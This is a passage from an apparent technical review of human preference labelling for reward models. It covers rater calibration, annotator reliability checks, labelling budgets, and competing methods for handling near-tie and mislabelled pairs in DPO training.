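Of the four, only *PEBS* works with a reward model for chatbot responses. People use a 0–100 scale in different ways, so the method fits a straight line for each rater that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating. The line has a slope and an offset, which is the person's rating for a response with a score of zero. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is noisy, so the method pulls it toward the average line. The rater's own slope gets the weight

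$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes across raters and $V$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. More ratings make $V$ smaller. If a rater's own slope had a weight of one half after 5 ratings, it would have a weight of about 0.8 after 20.

On PRISM, separate lines without this pull reduced the typical error from 25.5 points to 23.7, and adding the pull reduced it to 23.3. The full method beat a single shared line once a rater had given five ratings, but did worse with around three. Without the pull, separate lines needed 20 ratings per rater to match the shared line.

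Little of this gain carries over to comparisons. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, out of a total of 8.6%, but offsets cancel when one person compares two responses. Changing a positive slope doesn't reorder two responses either, so the reward model predicted 68.3% of choices correctly both with and without the correction. The correction still changes the size of the reward gap, which affects the Bradley–Terry loss. The average loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median change was near zero because a minority of raters accounted for the gain.

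The method also failed on some data. A formula used results from a short pilot to forecast the gain on four rating datasets to within 0.2 percentage points. On MultiPref, where annotators compare responses instead of rating them on a continuous scale, it predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. For reward models trained to score coherence, the correction helped on one base model, Phi-3, but made predictions much worse on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B.

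A follow-up experiment used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new DPO models on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points for Mistral-7B, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for Llama-3-8B in a single run. But the correction does not change which of a rater's two responses scores higher. If relabelling means choosing the higher-scoring response, the uncorrected reward model would have produced the same labels, so the gain may have little to do with the correction.

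### Small gains with screened annotators, larger ones with careless annotators

The faces and passages that Shejole and colleagues used can be checked against the person's real age and the passage's official reading level. Their model with a slope for each annotator improved accuracy on the faces by only 0.2 percentage points. Unreliable workers had already been removed from that dataset by testing them on faces with large age differences, so there was little carelessness left to correct. On the passages, the model improved accuracy by 1.6 points, and Crowd-BT was slightly more accurate still, at 70.0%.

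The gains grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, who chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or gave reversed answers. As the share of spammers rose to 44%, plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate, while models with annotator slopes stayed the most accurate. In fully simulated data, every method got worse as the researchers spread 25,000 comparisons over more workers, from 500 workers with 50 each to 8,000 with about three each.

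am-ELO's results follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues started with 33,000 conversations from 13,000 internet addresses, but kept only annotators with at least 50 votes. That left 42 people and 13% of the votes, so even a popular voting site had few annotators whose reliability the researchers were willing to estimate. The improvement in AUC, 0.008, is about as large as the reported variation of 0.007. To test whether am-ELO detects bad annotators, Liu and colleagues altered some people's real votes by reversing them, randomising them or turning them into ties. Detection reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of about 90%. This test shows that the model can find artificial misbehaviour, but not that real annotators with low slopes are careless.

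Aczel and colleagues provide the best evidence from real annotators of uneven quality. Their model assumes that each rater follows Bradley–Terry on some share of comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. They compared its rankings with the official leaderboard of an image-compression competition. Using raters whose colour vision, contrast sensitivity and screens had not been checked, the model identified the official winner in 61% of resamples, compared with 24% for a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that ignores rater quality. On the full dataset, their model did so in 99% of resamples and the Bayesian model in 75%.

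The rest of the ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose only from 0.837 to 0.843 with unscreened raters. Screening raters helped more than changing the model, since the simpler model found the winner 99% of the time with screened raters. The gains were smaller for chatbots. On HUMAINE, a dataset with more than 100,000 comparisons, the share of resamples with the right winner rose from 97.4% to 98.5%, and on MT-Bench both models always found the right winner.

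The advantage disappeared when there were few raters or few comparisons per rater, because the model had too little data to distinguish good raters from bad ones. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the image-compression study. The public leaderboard partly protects against a biased choice of reference, but an independent replication would be valuable.

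### What studies of ratings add

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a Rasch model to OpenAI's summarisation data. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on four seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several models and human writers. The Rasch model estimates each rater's severity and *centrality*, a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Unlike severity, centrality affects comparisons because it shrinks the gap between two scores.

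T5 had the highest average rating of the models, followed by a model trained on example summaries. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved to the top, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient or harsh raters had distorted the raw ranking.

That explanation is doubtful because most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a harsh rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers fitted the correction separately for each source because they could not estimate a joint model that included the source. Separate fits need not share a zero point, and a difference in zero points could itself change the ranking. There is no outside standard for judging which ranking is right, and the researchers call their results a proof of concept.

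*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether language models can stand in for people when researchers estimate difficulty. The study compared eight human raters with 17 language models of up to 14 billion parameters on 1,600 news summaries. It fitted a Rasch model to each group's ratings and defined *residual hardness* as the average distance between the actual ratings and the Rasch model's predictions. A summary has high residual hardness if raters give it unexpected scores even after the Rasch model accounts for its quality and the raters' severity.

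| Compared between people and language models | All raters | Three experts and seven larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated quality | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Residual hardness on each rating dimension | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The table shows rank correlations. Language models that judged quality better were no better at identifying which summaries people rate unpredictably. Difficulty also depended on the type of judgment. Checking a summary's factual consistency with the article was hard for language models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while judging coherence was hard for language models in 35% of cases and for people in 57%. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if its residual hardness was above the group's median.

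These correlations probably understate the true overlap, because an average over three or eight raters is noisy and noise pulls correlations toward zero. Cong and colleagues also caution that residual hardness does not measure an item's underlying difficulty, since it can come from disagreement or from a poorly fitting model. Their finding still limits what one can conclude from Lin and colleagues' result that a large reward model's score gap follows human confidence. A model can identify many pairs that people find clear, yet poorly predict which of the remaining pairs they find difficult.

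Sachdeva and Boudol show that high agreement can hide a faulty rating scale. Nine language models rated hateful comments on ten survey items, most with five answer options. On the items about violence, dehumanisation and genocide, the fitted thresholds between answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment. Yet agreement on the violence item was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. If a scale for rating chatbot responses had the same fault, a one-point gap between two responses would not always mean the same thing, however well the raters agreed.

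### Known answers and repeated pairs

Developers can look for careless annotators more cheaply by mixing in pairs with known answers, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say these pairs should have nearly certain answers and look enough like ordinary pairs that annotators can't recognise them. Developers can find candidates by selecting the pairs on which a reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and experts can then check them. Among the 10% of pairs with the most certain predictions, the reward model matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of six preference datasets.

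Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. A calculation shows why ten would be too few. Suppose a careful annotator gets 2% of them wrong and a careless one gets 10% wrong, the error rate of someone who guesses on a fifth of all pairs. If annotators must answer all ten questions correctly, 82% of careful annotators pass, but so do 35% of careless ones. If they answer fifty questions and may make up to two mistakes, 92% of careful annotators pass and only 11% of careless ones.

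In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared golden questions with pairs that contained an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". For each type of check, they compared accuracy on ordinary pairs between annotators who answered every check correctly and those who missed at least one. The difference was larger for golden questions, so these were better at identifying accurate annotators. The researchers suggest that golden questions also influenced behaviour more strongly, but the comparison doesn't show this.

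Golden questions with nearly certain answers mostly detect inattention, because even annotators with low slopes usually judge very clear pairs correctly. Closer pairs would better identify annotators who can see fine distinctions, but their correct answers are harder to establish in advance. If the reward model used to select golden questions gives higher scores to long answers, the questions would also penalise annotators who prefer short ones.

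Showing annotators the same pair twice can test how carefully they judge, even when the pair has no known answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this consistency because an expert who checks the labels may have different tastes from the annotator. Suppose an annotator has a firm preference on every pair but judges carefully only 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. The annotator would repeat a choice 82% of the time, compared with 100% for someone who is always careful. An expert who shares the annotator's taste on 70% of pairs would agree with 66% of the labels, compared with 70% if the annotator were always careful. Estimating the rate of careful judgment to within 20 percentage points would take about 22 repeated pairs or 540 expert checks, though about 35 checks would be enough if the expert shared the annotator's taste on every pair.

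This example assumes that annotators have firm preferences, which favours repetition. Even careful annotators change their choices on near-ties, so repeating a pair tests care better when the annotator is likely to have a clear preference.

Payment changes how many checks a developer needs. If passing a test earns a bonus, annotators can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. Both papers find mathematically that the loss from not observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of checks. Going from 25 checks to 100 would reduce the loss by a factor of about 2.4. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that pay proportional to measured quality makes the loss shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the same increase would reduce it by a factor of 4.

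### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Annotation software can also record how long each choice takes. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) studies the use of these times in preference learning. The usual explanation for a link between response time and preference strength is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the two options. This happens quickly when the options differ greatly in quality and takes longer when they are nearly tied.

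In the simplest version, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average decision time for a reward gap $g$ is $\tanh(g/2)/(g/2)$ times the average for an exact tie.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

Response times are most useful on clear pairs. Annotators almost always choose correctly at a gap of 3 or 6, but the expected decision time nearly halves as the gap grows from 3 to 6. It falls by only 8% between an exact tie and a gap of 1, which would be hard to see in a single judgment.

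Annotators comparing chatbot responses may spend most of the recorded time reading. In the gift-necklace pair, for example, a slow reader with a strong preference could take longer than a fast reader with none. An annotator who clicks without reading would appear to have a very strong preference. Researchers would need to adjust response times for text length and each person's usual speed before using them to indicate difficulty. None of the studies described here tests such a measure on long chatbot responses.

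### Spending 10,000 judgments

Suppose a developer can pay 100 annotators for 100 judgments each. The developer could collect one judgment on each of 10,000 pairs or five on each of 2,000 pairs. Assume that the true reward gap is 0.2 for a third of the pairs, 1 for another third, and 3 for the rest, and that all annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same reliability.

| | 10,000 pairs, one label each | 2,000 pairs, five labels each |
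|---|---|---|
| Variety of training pairs | Five times as much | Less |
| Final labels that favour the worse response | About 2,560 (26%) | About 360 (18%), by majority vote |
| Average agreement between annotators | Impossible to measure directly | Within about 1 percentage point |
| Difficulty of an individual pair | Only from a model's scores | Roughly, from the votes |
| Annotator reliability | Only through a reward model | From comparison with four other people on every pair |

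Five votes give only a rough indication of difficulty.

| True reward gap | 5–0 vote | 4–1 vote | 3–2 vote | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 32% | 61% | 59% |
| 1 | 21% | 40% | 39% | 88% |
| 3 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 99.9% |

In this example, 74% of the unanimous pairs have a gap of 3. Of the pairs with a 3–2 vote, 60% have a gap of 0.2 and 38% have a gap of 1. Five votes are therefore enough to separate most clear pairs from the rest, but not to reliably distinguish near-ties from moderately close pairs. They also can't distinguish a near-tie from a difference of taste.

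More detailed models need more labels. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds three properties of each item to the Dawid–Skene model: difficulty, discrimination and how easily an annotator can guess the answer. With only five labels per pair, estimates of these properties would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

The number of judgments per annotator also matters. On this mix of pairs, an annotator with a slope of 1 would be right about 74% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 about 66%. Even if the correct answers were known, 100 judgments would measure one person's accuracy only to within about 9 percentage points, barely enough to tell the two apart. With 1,000 annotators and 10 judgments each, the margin would be 27 points.

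The five labels per pair also need to come from overlapping groups of annotators. Suppose the developer divides the 100 annotators into 20 fixed teams of five, and each team labels its own 100 pairs. If a team often splits its votes, the developer can't tell whether the team was careless or received close pairs, because it shares no pairs with the other teams. Assigning a different mix of people to each pair avoids this problem. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish likewise recommend three to five raters per item, with overlap across raters and items.

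A compromise is to label 7,500 pairs once and another 500 pairs five times. This keeps most of the variety in pairs and measures average agreement to within about 2 percentage points. Each annotator would judge about 25 of the shared pairs, which is enough to detect someone who guesses most of the time but not to rank competent annotators. None of the studies in this section trained reward models on both extreme designs with the same budget, so they don't show which design produces the better model.

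### Has anyone used fitted human difficulty to order training?

The studies described so far used their fitted psychometric models to rank items, correct scores or identify unreliable annotators. None of them fitted a model to human judgments and then used the estimated pair difficulties to order reward-model training, though such a study may exist.

Most preference datasets would not support the experiment without additional labels. A developer could collect five votes on 2,000 pairs and start training with the unanimous ones, but the order would be coarse. To extend the order to a full dataset, the developer could train a model on those votes to predict the difficulty of the remaining pairs. The developer would need to check the predictions against human votes on new pairs, because the model might learn which topics or response lengths usually go with disagreement without learning which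 individual pairs are close.

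## Should difficult pairs be kept, dropped or treated differently?

A developer with one label per pair and a rough difficulty score can train on a difficult pair as usual, drop it, reverse its label, or reduce or change its role in training. The best choice depends on why the pair is difficult. Near-ties and mislabelled pairs need different treatment, but many experiments group them together.

### More information per label, less certainty about direction

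One argument for keeping near-ties, from the first section, is that their labels carry the most information about the reward gap. The amount is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a label favours the better response. But near-ties also need by far the most labels before anyone can say which response is better. For a 95% confidence interval around the vote share to exclude 50%, the number of labels must be about

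$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

This gives about 380 labels at $p = 0.55$ and 12 at $p = 0.75$. (The earlier figure of about 270 for the same near-tie used a looser standard, that the majority be right 95% of the time.)

| True reward gap | $p$ | Information per label | Estimated gap after 100 labels, 95% interval | Labels needed for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.248 | −0.2 to 0.6 | about 380 |
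| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 2.1 to 3.9 | very few |

Both calculations are correct. The first concerns the size of the gap, and the second concerns its sign. A hundred labels give a more precise estimate of the gap for the near-tie than for the clear pair, but the near-tie's interval still includes zero. The clear pair's interval is more than twice as wide but lies entirely on one side of zero.

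Most pairs get only one label, and the usual loss treats that label as certain. If the model initially scores both responses equally, the label pushes it toward the chosen response with a strength of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the pair is clear or close. Among 100 different near-ties with a true reward gap of 0.2, about 55 labels push toward the better response and 45 toward the worse one, a net 10 toward the better. For 100 pairs with a gap of 3, the net is about 90. The near-tie labels still favour the better response on average, but a model can benefit only by finding what the pairs have in common. If it memorises each pair, it also learns the 45 mistakes.

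How much a reward model can learn from a near-tie also depends on how the two responses differ. If the model adds up weighted features such as length and accuracy, a label's information about one weight is $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference between the two responses on that feature. The two "INFUSE" sentences differ by one preposition, so even a thousand labels would teach the model about little besides that preposition. A long, thorough answer and a short, direct one can also be equally good, but labels on that pair show how annotators weigh thoroughness against brevity.

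### Reward models trained on one group at a time

To test how pairs of each strength affect a reward model's training, Wang and colleagues sorted Anthropic's helpful and harmless data by the mean signed gap from their ten reward models. They divided the pairs into ten equal groups and trained a reward model from scratch on each.

| Pairs, from lowest to highest mean gap | Accuracy on validation pairs |
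|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than chance |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining groups | Clearly better than chance |
| Top 10% alone | Good, but not the best |

The sorting partly explains this result. The lowest groups contain the labels that contradict what the ten models learned from the whole dataset. A new model trained only on those labels learns roughly the opposite, so it does worse than chance on validation labels from the same source. This would happen whether the contradictory labels were mistakes or the real preferences of a minority. Reversing the lowest 20% of labels made them useful for training, but the reversed labels mostly repeat the ten models' predictions. GPT-4 disagreed with most of the lowest-ranked validation labels, which is better evidence that many are mistakes.

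Near-ties might still help a model refine the main distinctions after it has learned them from clear pairs. The second row doesn't rule this out, because training on each group separately doesn't test it.

When Wang and colleagues trained on the clearest 10% of pairs, the training loss fell quickly toward zero while the validation loss rose. They attribute this to the model learning surface patterns, so keeping only the easiest pairs may be risky for a reward model.

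They also trained reward models on the full dataset, with and without corrections for suspect labels. The uncorrected model was more accurate on the original validation labels, but its accuracy on GPT-4's labels fluctuated. During reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the language model drifted quickly and erratically with the uncorrected reward model, but steadily with the corrected one. GPT-4 also judged that the correction made answers to harmful prompts much better, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests. These results support correcting labels that look wrong, but provide little evidence about near-ties.

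### Damaging the labels on purpose

Wu reversed labels to see which ones a reward model depends on. The experiment used two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), and about 161,000 pairs from the same Anthropic data. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps in one condition and on the 30% with the largest in another.

Reversing the labels on close pairs almost eliminated the average reward gap on test pairs, while reversing those on clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's preference changed on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than errors on clear ones.

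The Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite. Of 30 labels on pairs with a gap of 0.2, about 16 or 17 are correct before the reversal and 13 or 14 after it. On pairs with a gap of 3, the number of correct labels falls from about 29 to 1 or 2. Wu doesn't explain how the study measured the gaps, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the gaps were signed, the lowest 30% would include many apparent mislabels, and reversing those should have helped, as it did for Wang and colleagues. The result is weak evidence about near-ties until someone repeats the experiment and reports how the gaps were measured.

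Wu reversed labels at random, which makes the results easier to interpret. The average reward gap halved with about 16% of labels wrong for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Noisier labels should lead to smaller gaps, so this does not necessarily mean the reward models got worse. With 16% of labels reversed at random, a true gap of 3 looks like a gap of about 1.4, and the better response still scores higher. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points with 30% of labels reversed.

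But the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. Noisy labels may therefore make a reward model rely more on superficial features, which would be a drawback of training on many near-ties.

### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues propose dropping the pairs that are hardest for a model to learn. Their method, Selective DPO, ranks pairs by validation loss and trains only on those with the lowest loss. On UltraFeedback, the researchers kept the easiest half.

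The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4-Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Training on UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
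| DPO with suspect labels reversed | 15.4% | 13.1% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 15.2% | 12.7% | 17.7% | 14.8% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

The gains are large, though Gao and colleagues copied the score for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings could account for some of the gap. But they also ran comparisons with the same settings for four models and two datasets, and training on the easier pairs did better each time, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. Raw win rates rose more than length-controlled ones, and they acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer answers.

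Filtering also lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after DPO on all the pairs, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60%, and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues say this happened because many mathematical pairs were among the hard ones removed, and because the model often gave a correct answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. The other three models lost between about one and six points. Filtering can therefore raise the win rate on general chat prompts while weakening a skill that the discarded pairs taught.

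Near-ties could explain why reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help in Gao and colleagues' work. A moderate number of outright mistakes could also explain it. If 10 of 40 hard pairs are mislabelled, reversing all 40 corrects 10 labels and spoils 30. Wang and colleagues reversed only the lowest 20% of a different dataset, where errors were probably more concentrated.

The second row of the table is a better test, because Gao and colleagues reversed only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's scores. Win rates rose by less than one point, so the mistakes that ArmoRM can detect probably explain little of the benefit of filtering, though mistakes it can't detect might explain more.

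**Do larger models need less filtering?** When Gao and colleagues trained models of three sizes, the share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for the smallest model to 71% for the middle one and 81% for the largest. These percentages are the peaks of parabolas fitted to noisy scores from ten runs per size, so they are imprecise, but the increase with model size is plausible.

The first section gave two possible explanations. Small models may be unable to represent the harder distinctions, or larger models may be less affected by incorrect labels. Wu's experiment lends some support to the second, since the larger model tolerated about twice as many random reversals. However, the two models also differed in architecture. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by checking the labels on hard pairs, then testing whether small models still fail to learn from the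 correct ones. Either way, a filter tuned for a small model could discard pairs that a larger model can use.

### Keeping the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse. They rank pairs by signed implicit reward gap and keep the lowest 10%. The next table compares this subset with a random 10% and the full dataset. RewardBench, the benchmark for the reward models, contains pairs in which one response is known to be better. The DPO columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

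| Dataset | Reward model: lowest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: lowest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the selected pairs worked better than training on a random sample of the same size in all eight comparisons. With DPO, the gains are small, at around one point each, and a single AlpacaEval score in this range has a standard error of about 1.3 points. But it would be surprising if chance alone favoured the selected pairs every time.

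The reward models' average scores also don't show losses on particular skills. On Skywork, training on the selected tenth raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 68.9% with the full data to 77.9%, but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. Dropping the easy pairs can therefore harm some skills as much as dropping the hard ones.

Qi and colleagues justify their choice with the size of the DPO gradient, the change that one pair makes to the model:

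$$\text{gradient size} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta} \right\rVert$$

Here $\Delta$ is the implicit gap and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Their argument that near-ties give the strongest training signal is based on the middle factor. But the last factor measures how much changing the parameters can change the gap, and it tends to be small when two responses share nearly all their words. They also argue that the model is highly uncertain about near-ties, but this doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn, since the result of a coin toss is just as uncertain.

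One of their own results suggests that many of the pairs with the very lowest gaps are mislabeled. On SHP, keeping 10% of the pairs gave a RewardBench score of 70.6%, but keeping only the lowest 5% gave 62.8%. A shortage of data probably didn't cause the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough for a score of 73.3%. More likely, the pairs with the lowest signed gaps have labels that the scoring model confidently contradicts.

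### Do the different measures explain the conflict?

The two rules would be exact opposites if they were calculated from the same model's gaps, because the loss rises as the signed gap falls. But they used different scorers and kept different amounts of data.

| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | The model to be trained, after DPO on half of the same data | Another model that already had preference training |
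| Pairs kept | The 50% with the lowest loss | The 10% with the lowest signed gap |
| Label that the scorer confidently contradicts | Dropped first | Kept first |
| Main comparison | All pairs | All pairs and a random 10% |

The choice of scorer may matter most. When an outside model disagrees with a label, one of them is wrong. Selecting these pairs can help correct mistakes that other models are also likely to make, provided the labels come from a more reliable source than the scorer, but it collects mislabelled pairs if the labelling was careless. A scorer trained on half of the dataset may also disagree with a correct label simply because that label is unusual in the dataset.

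On UltraFeedback, the two sets of results also conflict less than the recommendations do. Gao and colleagues found that training on the easiest half of the pairs worked better than training on the full data, while Qi and colleagues found that training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps worked about as well as training on the full data. These findings could both be true, but some conflict remains, because the idea that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity does not explain why they would beat a random sample of the same size.

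Qi and colleagues include a baseline called SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues. It did no better than random selection in any of the four length-controlled DPO comparisons. But they describe SDPO as choosing pairs with large policy gaps and low reward-model uncertainty, while Gao and colleagues' own method ranks pairs by validation loss, so this comparison doesn't show how well that method works. A fair test would apply both measures to the same dataset, keep the same number of pairs, and put near-ties and strongly negative gaps in separate groups.

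The version of the dataset could matter too. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that affected the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Results for "hard" pairs in an uncorrected copy might mostly reflect the bug.

### Using near-ties as examples

Pang and colleagues keep the near-ties but stop treating them as comparisons. They measure difficulty by the gap between the stored ratings, which can't be negative, so their hard pairs are those the rater found close. In a first experiment, they split UltraFeedback into three levels by rating gap, took 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. Win rates fell as the gap shrank. On the closest pairs, the loss fell more slowly and the model learned less well to separate chosen from rejected responses.

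Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the clearer pairs, sorted from large to small rating gaps. It then switches to ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. The loss for a chosen response of $T$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

which rewards the model for making each token more likely given the tokens before it. The rejected response plays no part.

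This makes the method less sensitive to labelling errors. If two responses are equally good, it hardly matters which one serves as the example. The danger is that both may be bad, since two responses rated 3 have the same rating gap as two rated 8.

| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
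| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts. For Mistral-7B, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.1% to 7.7% and barely changed the Arena-Hard score.

To see where the gain came from, Pang and colleagues compared four versions on AlpacaEval 2: randomly ordered DPO, sorted DPO, sorted DPO without the near-ties, and full MixDPO. Sorting alone helped, and supervised training on the near-ties gave a higher length-controlled score than dropping them. This supports keeping near-ties as supervised examples, but the next results show that the gain is fragile.

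| Version of MixDPO | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training below a rating gap of 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Below a gap of 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Below a gap of 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Closest tenth exchanged with the next-closest tenth | 8.7% | 30.3% |

With the threshold at 1.5, about half of the dataset goes to supervised training, and the model's length-controlled win rate is no better than before preference training. Supervised training on every chosen response in UltraFeedback worked even worse, with a length-controlled win rate of 0.3%, so the chosen responses are evidently not good examples in general.

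Pang and colleagues present the last row as evidence that the method tolerates rating errors, because the score is still close to those of the other methods. But the exchange removed the whole length-controlled advantage over DPO. The closest tenth may need different treatment from the next, or scores may vary a lot between training runs. Repeated runs with different random seeds would help decide between these explanations. Measuring closeness with a reward model also brought the length-controlled score below DPO's, although that run used a learning rate one tenth as large.

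### Likelihood displacement

Pang and colleagues attribute the trouble with near-ties to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses less likely, including the chosen one. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes in probability, which can be the same whether both responses become more likely or less likely.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Ratio of the two changes |
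|---|---|---|---|
| Intended result | Twice as likely | Unchanged | 2 |
| Displacement | Half as likely | A quarter as likely | 2 |

In the second case, the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both. Near-ties are especially vulnerable if the two responses share most of their words, as the "INFUSE" sentences do, because making the rejected response less likely tends to make the chosen one less likely too. Supervised training avoids this because it only raises the probability of the chosen response.

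This explanation is reasonable, but there is little evidence that displacement explains MixDPO's advantage. If displacement were the main obstacle, other ways of preventing it should also help. Pang and colleagues tried three, including DPOP, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model, and a method that adds the supervised loss to DPO on every pair. All three had length-controlled win rates between 4.2% and 4.6%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Removing the pairs most likely to cause displacement, according to a separate score, gave 8.1% at best.

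They also trained on exact ties in the ratings, using either 2,000 pairs of good responses or 2,000 pairs of bad ones. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% with the good pairs and 2.9% with the bad pairs, while Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%. These small changes in opposite directions suggest that models learn little from rated ties alone, but not that a modest number of ties ruins a model.

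### Why the gains can't be compared across papers

Filtering and MixDPO each seem to add five to seven points to Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on UltraFeedback, but the two papers report very different baseline scores for ordinary DPO.

| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | In Gao and colleagues | In Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 6.8% |
| Selective DPO | 24.9% | 8.9% |
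| MixDPO | – | 14.4% |

The DPO scores may even come from the same trained model. Gao and colleagues took theirs from the SimPO paper, while Pang and colleagues downloaded the models released with that paper and had GPT-4.1 judge new answers. The change of judge probably explains most of the difference between the scores.

It also changes the ranking. SimPO and Selective DPO both beat ordinary DPO in the first column, but neither does in the second. Selective DPO still has a large advantage in raw win rate in Pang and colleagues' results, at 30.4% against 16.8%, so its benefit there depends on whether longer answers should count as better. Gains of a few points and the order of the methods may not carry over from one paper to another.

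### Softer labels

A developer can also keep every comparison and reduce the influence of doubtful ones. Label smoothing replaces the certainty of a hard label with a chance $\alpha$ that the label is wrong. If $d$ is the model's reward gap in favour of the chosen response, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\sigma(-d)$$

A wider gap always lowers the loss with a hard label, but with smoothing the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is 2.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.4 for $\alpha = 0.4$.

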